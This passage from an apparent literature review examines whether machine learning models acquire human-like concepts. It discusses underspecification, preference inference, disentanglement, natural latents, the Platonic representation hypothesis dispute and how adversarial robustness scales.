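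*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how people and neural networks handle abstract rules and statistical patterns that closely resemble them. Players uncovered tiles on a seven-by-seven grid, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Some boards followed one of eight abstract rules, such as symmetry. Others were designed to closely match the local statistics of those boards, such as how often neighbouring tiles shared a colour, without following the rule. People did better on the rule-based boards, whereas neural networks trained on each kind did slightly better on the statistical imitations. The networks had apparently learned regularities that accompany a rule without learning the rule itself. However, they were small and had seen only these grids,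 while the people had a lifetime of experience with shapes.

### Nobody recorded the relevant facts

Some concepts depend on what goes on in people's minds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that is trying to work out what a person wants, and they grant it perfect knowledge of what that person would do in every situation. They describe behaviour π as the product of a reward function R, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into actions, so that p(R) = π. At least three pairs reproduce any behaviour exactly:

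- a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the least rewarding action, with those rewards reversed;
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces π, with no preferences at all.

Watching the person for longer cannot distinguish these three, because they predict the same actions in every situation. Asking the person what they want doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, and the AI would have to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

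Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, which would normally help, makes the problem worse here, because the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest. An account that people would find reasonable, with real preferences and real biases such as loss aversion, is more complex. The AI therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot provide. The simplicity argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to describe something. The result is also about preferences, and gives no reason to think that a model can't learn "cow" from data. It is most worrying for the concepts that safety researchers care about, such as what a user really wants.

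### What the theorems prove

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems in support of the absent-concept argument. One theorem, about averages over all possible answer keys, supports step 1, that a learner needs some bias, but doesn't show that the bias has to be human. Another shows that for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly even though a different learner does perfectly. Neither theorem shows that this happens on any task people care about.

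Goldblum and colleagues object that real data are far more compressible than a random draw. They also show how little there is to learn from random data. Of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most about one in 500 can come from a program at least ten digits shorter than the string. A random labelling is therefore almost certain to have no pattern to learn, and they prove that, with enough randomly labelled data, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

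A theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, is closer to the point. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one of the factors that vary in the data. Suppose a collection of images shows discs whose size s and brightness b vary independently, both along the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new quantities:

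u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out s and b. A model that uses u and v can therefore generate exactly the same images with the same frequencies. A person would say that size and brightness are the real factors, but a learner can't discover this from unlabelled images alone, however many it sees. Locatello and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, not only those that follow bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to remix such factors so that each new one depends on all the old ones and the data look identical.

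They note that the theorem covers arbitrary processes for generating data. Real processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit, so disentangling may still be possible in practice. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only separate, unlabelled observations. Labels, or the way a scene changes over time in a video, might let the learner choose between representations that fit those observations equally well.

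To see how much this matters in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and settings together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a network's starting values. The researchers also could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. When settings that worked on one dataset and measure were tried on a different dataset and measure, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 54.9 per cent of the time.

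### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ties also occur in models that people use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Daily case counts from the first weeks fit both pairs equally well, however accurate the counts are. But in the model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5 per cent with the second. Epidemiologists deal with this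 by using a different kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a much larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

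| Network | Ordinary test images | Heavily pixelated | Strongly altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The runs were practically indistinguishable on ordinary images, but the ResNet-50s differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The ordinary test had not determined how the networks would handle pixelation, so that depended on the random seed. Scale greatly improved average accuracy. It reduced the spread between runs for pixelation but increased it for contrast, even though all the BiT runs shared the same earlier training and so had less room to differ.

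Language models varied too. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times, then made 20 versions of each resulting model by training it further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The final models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

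These failures differ from the ones Ilyas and colleagues studied, in which a model loses accuracy if it gives up non-robust features. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural conflict and give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. When a task is only underspecified, a better-behaved model would score just as well, but nothing in training favors it. It might then be possible to add a human preference without losing accuracy, which makes the case for priors easier to accept.

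Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that the problem can persist even with infinite data. They trained a small language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and an a never follows a b. When given openings such as "abaa", which break the rule about order, the model still made the numbers match 43.7 per cent of the time, whereas an untrained model never did. Two other models, which received additional helpful or misleading examples, achieved the same test loss but behaved very differently on these openings. Since such openings never occur in the training distribution, no amount of data from it could favour one behaviour over another. The model's tendency to match the numbers came from an inductive bias that nobody had designed with that rule in mind.

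### Does broader data break the ties?

Defenders of scale can reply that modern training sets are more varied than the cow collection. The web has pictures of cows on beaches and in lorries, so a model trained on them no longer has to choose between concepts that fit the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues' analysis partly supports this. If every possible sequence has some chance of appearing in the training data, then in principle only one pattern of behaviour fits perfectly. But they also prove, for an idealised kind of text, that a model can come as close as you like to the true distribution and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt. With broad data, competing concepts fit almost equally well instead of exactly equally well, and it is uncertain which one a network will learn.

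Broader data also doesn't help with things that people habitually leave out. Someone who posts a photo of a cat and a dog rarely mentions which is on the left, how many animals there are or that there is no parrot. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions from which models learn to connect pictures with words. They estimate that in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, spatial relations appear in 0.1 per cent of captions, negation in 0.1 per cent, temporal relations in 0.2 per cent and counting in 1.7 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the word "black" alone.

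On tests of these four skills, open models that had not been trained on data requiring the skills averaged 54 percentage points below people. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Kamath and colleagues extrapolate from the trend and estimate that CLIP, a widely used type of model for matching images to text, would need an unmanageable amount of data or number of parameters to reach human level. These models are well behind today's best, so the results are a better guide to what models learn from ordinary captions than to what AI can do. The evidence in those captions is rare, but 0.1 per cent of two billion is still two million captions.

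Asking for the missing information did help. For the same photographs, the instructions behind two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of counting and spatial relations as those behind an older one. Kamath and colleagues wrote further instructions that also brought out negation and time, and training on data collected with them improved the models. *Human alignment of neural network representations* similarly found that a model's training data and objective affected how well it matched people's judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out, while its size and architecture made almost no difference. Kamath and colleagues' remedy is more data, so it partly fits the scaling view. It's also an explicit human prior, because someone decided which distinctions mattered and had people write them down.

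### Does simplicity favour human concepts?

When several concepts fit the data equally well, a general preference for simple hypotheses might lead a model to choose the one people would. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an older language model, strongly favours number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that larger versions do so even more. Untrained networks of the same design share this preference. If human concepts are usually the simplest ones that fit the data, no one needs to build them in, and making models larger might even help.

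"Simple" does not mean the same for a person and a network. To a network that starts from pixels, "green in the lower half" is a much simpler rule than one that recognises a cow from every angle. Likewise, "white pixels" is a simpler rule than one that recognises a husky. Whether a concept is good also depends on its use. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a given set of questions, so different questions may call for a different abstraction. Simplicity probably rules out a vast number of bizarre hypotheses, but it is less useful for choosing between two short ones. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it favours the wrong hypotheses about human preferences.

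### Human-made data

The best reply to step 4 is that people made most of the data. Web text, image labels and ratings of a model's answers all reflect distinctions that people draw, so learning those distinctions should help a model predict the data.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give this idea a mathematical form. They assume that hidden, human-interpretable concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a passage x and the word that follows it. They then prove that a model trained to predict the next word ends up with activations f(x) that are approximately

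f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)] + b,

where p(c = cᵢ | x) is the probability of each combination of concepts given the passage, and A and b are fixed. In other words, the activations are a weighted mixture of how likely the various concepts are. The proof requires, among other things, that the text nearly reveals which concepts produced it and that the model learns the true next-word probabilities.

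This is encouraging, but the theory assumes human concepts from the start. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which develops a similar theory, even defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values correspond to distinct human-interpretable attributes. If a stranger set of variables could have generated the same text and met the same conditions, the theorem would apply equally to that set. The theorem also leaves the concepts mixed together by A, and separating them takes further work, often with labelled examples.

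Human data may also teach a slightly different concept from the one people intend. In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the researcher Leo Gao points out that predicting what people write about trees requires a model of how people decide that something is a tree, and a convincing plastic tree can fool them. People mean actual trees and would correct themselves if they learned more, but the corrected concept is less useful for predicting what they will write. Training on people's feedback has the same limitation, since the feedback comes from the same fallible judgement. Gao still has some hope, because some concepts may be universal enough for a very different system to share them. An AI could also learn a concept without acting on it. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human data make human-like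 concepts more salient to AIs, but holds that this "doesn't help much" in getting AIs to care about them.

A model that has already read about cows in barns, rivers and lorries comes to the tied photographs with higher odds in favour of shape than 1 to 4, say 9 to 1. The photographs still multiply the odds by 1, so it finishes at 9 to 1 and will probably recognise the cow on sand. What it learned earlier from text serves as its prior for the new task.

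For this concept, step 5 is wrong. The people who wrote about cows weren't trying to encode anything, so the model learned the concept without an explicit human prior. Even on this reply, though, the photographs were not enough, and the missing preference came from people. One could object that it came from the world, since unlabelled video of farms would also show cows leaving the grass. That is plausible for cows but much less plausible for concepts such as rudeness, which depend on how people react. Whether learners would arrive at human concepts without any human text is a separate question.

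Step 5 is more convincing where human-made data leave something out or get it wrong. Web data already showed that cows can stand on sand, but Kamath and colleagues had to ask people to write down which objects were to the left of others.

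## Would different learners arrive at human concepts anyway?

Step 4 of the absent-concept argument was that ordinary training does not guarantee that a model's inductive bias will agree with people's. One reply is that much of the agreement can come from the world itself. If some groupings are far more useful than others for predicting almost anything, very different learners should end up with the same groupings, whether or not they train on human text.

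The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the physical claim that what matters about a system from far away takes much less information to describe than the system itself. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effect on a thermometer depends on little besides its temperature. Wentworth claims that these short summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. The review *Natural Abstractions* separates this hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of natural abstractions, and learners could converge even if that account is wrong.

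### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a hidden variable that neither observes directly. Their latents may be quite different. Alice wants to be sure that she could work hers out from Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions:

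- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two leaves from the same tree, which is either an oak or a maple. For simplicity, assume the leaves have only their species in common, so within a species their lengths vary independently.

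| Candidate for Λ | Are the leaves independent once you know it? | Does either leaf alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | No | Yes, trivially |
| The species | Yes | Yes |
| The species and the first leaf's length | Yes | No |

Only the species meets both conditions, so it is a natural latent. If Bob uses the last candidate instead, Alice can still recover the species from it by ignoring the length. She can also recover the species from any other latent Bob might use, because both leaves reveal the species, so it is something they share, and any variable that makes them independent must include everything they share. But if Alice's latent included the first leaf's length and Bob's included the second leaf's, neither could work out the other's latent, even though their predictions were identical.

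Only natural latents give this guarantee, because Bob could use either whole leaf as his latent. Once one leaf is completely known, there is no further connection between the two to explain. Alice can work out her latent in both cases only if each leaf reveals it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for that. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was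 more common in the first batch.

The assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and agree on the probability of every possible observation of them. Both latents must also account for the whole connection between the two parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. If the tree's age affected the size of both leaves, knowing the species would no longer make them independent. But adding the age to the latent would violate redundancy, because one leaf doesn't reveal a tree's exact age.

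The theorems also don't show that Alice can find the translation in practice, or that a trained network will represent the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent it, though this is an intuition they have not proved. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so it should suit any system that can pass on only a limited amount of information.

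Still, the result helps with Locatello and colleagues' discs, where a learner couldn't distinguish size and brightness from mixtures of the two. If the discs come in pairs that share a size but differ independently in brightness, then size, rather than a mixture, is the natural latent of each pair.

The theorem doesn't help with the collection in which every cow stands on grass. If the cow fills the top half of the picture and the grass fills the bottom half, the natural latent of the two halves is "cow on grass", and any number of learners could agree on it perfectly. A person who has seen cows on sand would make different predictions from those learners, so the theorem doesn't link that person's concept of a cow to the learners' concept.

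### Useful concepts and unique ones

A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. A short summary can be useful even if there are other good ways to summarise the same thing. Languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are nearly identical.

Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators. When sailing between two islands, they track the position of a third "reference" island against the stars, and sometimes that island is imaginary. Some Western anthropologists mistook it for a refuge in case of trouble, while the navigators found it extremely hard to understand maps drawn from above. Both groups could find their way across the sea, but they used concepts suited to different tools.

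The reply in defence of the hypothesis was that minds may use different abstractions, but the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but if two people both have one, their concepts won't differ only slightly. This would explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples. The claim matters for safety because an almost correct concept is harder to notice than a missing one. Leo Gao's plastic tree may be a counterexample. "A tree" and "something people would take for a tree" differ in very few cases, and a learner could have good reasons to use either.

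Learners also need a reason to summarise. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with the task of turning the top half of a picture black and the bottom half white. A short program needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half", but a program of unlimited length can list the right colour for every pixel without using either. Real networks have limited capacity, so they face some pressure to summarise. Larger ones may face less, which would fit the *Latent Taxonomies* result.

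### "Tree" and "betrayal"

Rohin Shah started a similar argument in the 80th issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* by predicting that AI systems would become more interpretable as they began to use human concepts. He thought that even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably think in terms people could understand, but that much more intelligent ones would find better, alien concepts. This resembles a prediction by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

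A commenter objected that Shah treated concepts as points on a single line from worse to better, so that any improving system would have to pass through human concepts. If concepts can vary in many ways, a system could go from below human level to above it using concepts that predict as well as ours but look nothing like them.

Another commenter answered that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, so aliens who paid attention would notice them too. Aliens could also notice the patterns of behaviour that people call anger and sadness without having human-like minds. Shah agreed. Richard Ngo accepted the point about trees but not as a general rule. Ngo argued that what counts as betrayal depends on how human minds work, and therefore on other people's abstractions, and that most key human values are high-level concepts of this sort.

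Shah replied that the concept of betrayal would also be heavily determined for an AI that has to deal with people. An AI that never had to deal with people might not need it, just as one that never had to deal with Earth wouldn't need "tree". On this view, human minds are part of the environment an AI has to predict. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the more general point that when enough influential agents use a concept, it becomes useful for predicting things far away from those agents.

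This is a good reason to expect such an AI to have some concept close to betrayal, but a weaker reason to expect exactly the human one. An AI that bargains with people might need only the concept "has lost their trust", which also covers honest mistakes. Betrayal is also not obviously a natural latent. To be one, it would have to be possible to tell from each of its separate effects, such as one friend's anger or another's silence, that a betrayal had taken place, and those effects would have to be independent of each other once you knew about it.

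In the same discussion, Wentworth conceded that an AI could in principle reason about molecules alone, never treat any lump of matter as a human who means something, and lose no predictive power. Shah expected the systems people actually build to be able to use the human level of description. If so, that is presumably because simulating molecules takes far too much computation, not because prediction itself requires human concepts.

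Donald Hobson argued that different learners could arrive at different concepts. Some image classifiers roughly matched human accuracy on ImageNet but made mistakes that people wouldn't, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. Hobson also pointed to a possible selection effect, since people wouldn't know about useful concepts they couldn't form.

Shah replied that these classifiers were far below human level on other image tasks. People could easily interpret their simplest features, which detect edges, curves and colours. In Shah's view, the strange high-level features were bad concepts that worked only because ImageNet is such a narrow test. Shah added that people presumably lack the data, computation or something similar needed to find better, alien concepts, and that an AI at a comparable level would face the same limits.

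Hobson then suggested testing the two views by comparing the classifiers with small children. If the classifiers' concepts were bad only because the classifiers lacked resources, small children should have similarly bad ones. If the children's concepts and the classifiers' differed without either set being uniformly better, there would have to be more than one path. Hobson added that even if there were a single scale, a system would be hard to understand if a third of its concepts were below human level, a third at it and a third above it.

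The answer may well depend on the type of concept. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there may be no better way to recognize dogs or tables than by the features people use, so a system that already does this reliably need not develop stranger versions of those concepts as it improves. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay also considers concepts people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would treat a piece of wood as a pawn without the game, so it is unclear why a learner with other purposes would arrive at the same concept.

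### Do trained networks converge?

Huh and colleagues made a version of this question measurable. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in training data, in objective, and in whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality.

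Their main measure compares which items two models place close together. Take n photographs with captions, and give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair i, find the k photographs whose activations are nearest to those for photograph i, and the k captions nearest to caption i. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write the average overlap as

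S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k,

where Nᵢ is the set of nearest neighbours in each model. If three of the ten nearest photographs belong to the same pairs as three of the ten nearest captions, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), or 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,001 pairs. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap tends to rise as models become more capable.

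### The dispute of 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make models look more alike. One reason is width, the number of values d in each activation. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarities among all n test inputs, and the CKA score grows roughly in proportion to d/n even for unrelated models. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected because its chance level depends on k, the number of neighbours compared, instead of d.

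The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 have 2,304, so the best match between deeper models is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues use null calibration. They shuffle the inputs to one model, so that the photographs no longer match the captions, and recompute the score many times. A high percentile of the results gives a threshold c. If s is the real score and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

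(s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

Suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. After calibration, the small models score 0.22 and the large ones 0.14, so the score falls with model size instead of rising.

After calibration, the upward trend in the global measures largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

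You et al. objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the test inputs with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links two models share. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with the models' capability.

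When they gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. But their stricter settings are very demanding. The middle one reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001 for a 10 per cent difference in length.

The spanning tree may reflect less global structure than it appears to, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with model size.

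Shi and colleagues also challenge the finding that global convergence largely disappears. Because null calibration takes the maximum over all layers, its threshold rises with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's features separately, without measuring how well the models matched. When they prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had and compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Whether models converge globally is therefore unresolved.

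In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. It collapses on larger sets if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same, and they concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the test becoming stricter, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,000 items but the nearest 0.01 per cent of 100,000. When k grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

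Shi and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why models agree better on neighbours than on distances. In a simplified mathematical model, two learners with different objectives rank distances in the same order but stretch them differently. However, several of the theory's predictions failed in their experiments on ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

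Whichever side of this dispute is right, vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, and the overlap grows with capability. This moderately supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because knowing which things belong together is a large part of having a concept.

### When models agree with each other but not with people

None of these scores compares a model with a person. Suppose four photographs show a cow on grass, a horse on grass, a cow on sand and a horse on sand. Two models that go by the background will both treat the two grass photographs as nearest neighbours, and the two sand photographs as nearest neighbours. With k = 1, the models' overlap is 1. A person who goes by the animal pairs cow with cow and horse with horse, so that person's overlap with either model is 0.

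Models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed convergence partly to similar training data and objectives, which could lead many models to the same non-human concept. Agreement with a language model is at least indirect evidence about people, because people wrote its training text. But people leave a great deal out of what they write, as the LAION captions showed, so direct comparisons with human judgements are a better test.

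Some adversarial examples lead several networks to the same answer, one that people would not give. Researchers had mostly explained the patterns behind these examples either as noise or, like Ilyas and colleagues, as real features of the data. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) suggests that some of these patterns may instead be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

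The Doppler effect is a familiar example. A passing train's horn seems to change pitch even though the horn itself stays the same, which a naive listener might not realize. Once scientists understood the cause, they could use the shift to measure speed, as weather forecasters now do.

The Gibbs phenomenon is an example closer to machine learning. Mathematicians can approximate a signal that jumps by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots at the jump. Going from 5 waves to 125 squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is, but the sum gives the wrong value for the signal beside it. If some non-robust features are artefacts like this, a larger network would not necessarily remove them.

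Networks share these features, which people don't see, either because the features are real patterns in the world or because they are artefacts of the similar ways networks process images.

That doesn't make the human view right. Buckner recalls a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought evolution gives us some justification for preferring "green", because it shaped our ancestors to notice features that helped them survive. But he also expected mature sciences to gradually give up our intuitive sense of similarity, and Buckner thinks neural networks might help them do so.

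Buckner's main example is protein folding. In its first competition, AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it did so by using patterns spread along the whole protein chain that people can't follow. Before relying on such patterns, scientists would have to work out whether they are artefacts and, if so, where they come from. Even then, an explanation based on those patterns might never make anyone feel they understand. A human prior that removed every such pattern might make a model easier to understand, but scientists could also lose the predictions they most need from it.

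## Does scale make models robust?

Defenders of scale also predict that larger models trained on more data will be harder to fool, which is easier to test than the claim that models converge on shared concepts. Researchers have tested this prediction in three ways, with very different results. They have scaled up ordinary training, which rewards only correct labels, and adversarial training, in which people decide beforehand which changes a model must withstand. They have also collected more varied data.

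### Scaling ordinary training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On its main CIFAR-10 list, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A normally trained network, listed for comparison, classifies 94.78 per cent of the original photographs correctly and 0.0 per cent of the attacked ones.

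Making such networks larger doesn't obviously help. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv2, a family of image networks that learn from photographs without labels, on finding pictures of the same landmark. Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 3 steps brought the retrieval score below 1.6 per cent at every size, from 21 million to 300 million parameters. That range is fairly narrow, but the scores show no upward trend to extrapolate to larger models.

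Training on web-scale data did not make CLIP, which learns to match images to captions, robust. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimated that images can vary in more than 135,000 independent directions, out of a possible 150,528, while CLIP still matches them strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs of one kind of scene vary in about 20. A string of random letters gave much the same result as a meaningful phrase. The search for matching images started from random noise, which may inflate the count. Even so, CLIP matched a vast range of images to "bedroom" that no person would.

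### Why robustness takes more examples

There is a theoretical reason to expect more data to help. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, even when the same simple rule is both accurate and robust.

Suppose each input has 10,000 measurements. In one class, each measurement averages either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that the learner has to discover. The other class has the same pattern with opposite signs. Every measurement also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all its examples and uses the result as its weights. An adversary who knows the weights can shift each measurement by up to 0.5.

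| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

After one example, the weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the resulting errors largely cancel out across the 10,000 measurements. But the adversary can push every measurement in the harmful direction, so the errors add up. More examples make the weights less noisy. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid needing extra examples for robustness in a setting like this. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, while one example can still be enough for ordinary accuracy.

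Here, ordinary training eventually produces a robust classifier because the most accurate rule is also robust. In the earlier example with features A and B, the most accurate rule was fragile, so more samples did not help. Photographs seem to pose both problems. Training on more photographs has not made ordinarily trained networks robust, but it does help adversarially trained ones.

Some of the extra images don't even need labels. A widely used form of adversarial training, called TRADES, minimises

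ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct label, the maximum runs over the permitted changes δ, and KL measures how much two outputs differ. The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards giving the same answer before and after the worst permitted change, and it doesn't contain y, so an unlabelled image will do. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, note that earlier researchers had gained a lot of robustness from unlabelled images, and also from synthetic ones. The top five networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list all depend on at least 50 million synthetic images.

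### A scaling law with a ceiling

The most detailed study of how far this approach can go is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven image generators or settings, which ranged from poor to very realistic. The researchers then fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

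L = A/Nᵅ + B′/Dᵝ + E′.

A, α and β are constants, while B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the images are. As the network and the dataset grow without limit, the first two terms shrink to zero but E′ remains. More realistic images reduce E′.

The formula helped them use their computation more efficiently. It showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size did about one percentage point better with the same amount of training computation. Their largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record.

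The longer-term forecast was much less encouraging. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, which they estimated was also human performance, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic CIFAR-10 images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Their record network had used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

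Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, after training 320 networks. They fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy at each level of computation and found an exponent of only 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 60 per cent to about 61.4 per cent. However, they used at most a million synthetic images, and their formula combined network size and the amount of data into a single measure of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues showed that how a computation budget is divided between the two makes a considerable difference.

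### People make mistakes on these images too

People may not do much better than the predicted ceiling of 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of the research team. On average, the three identified about 64 per cent correctly. Assuming they would have got all the other test images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent.

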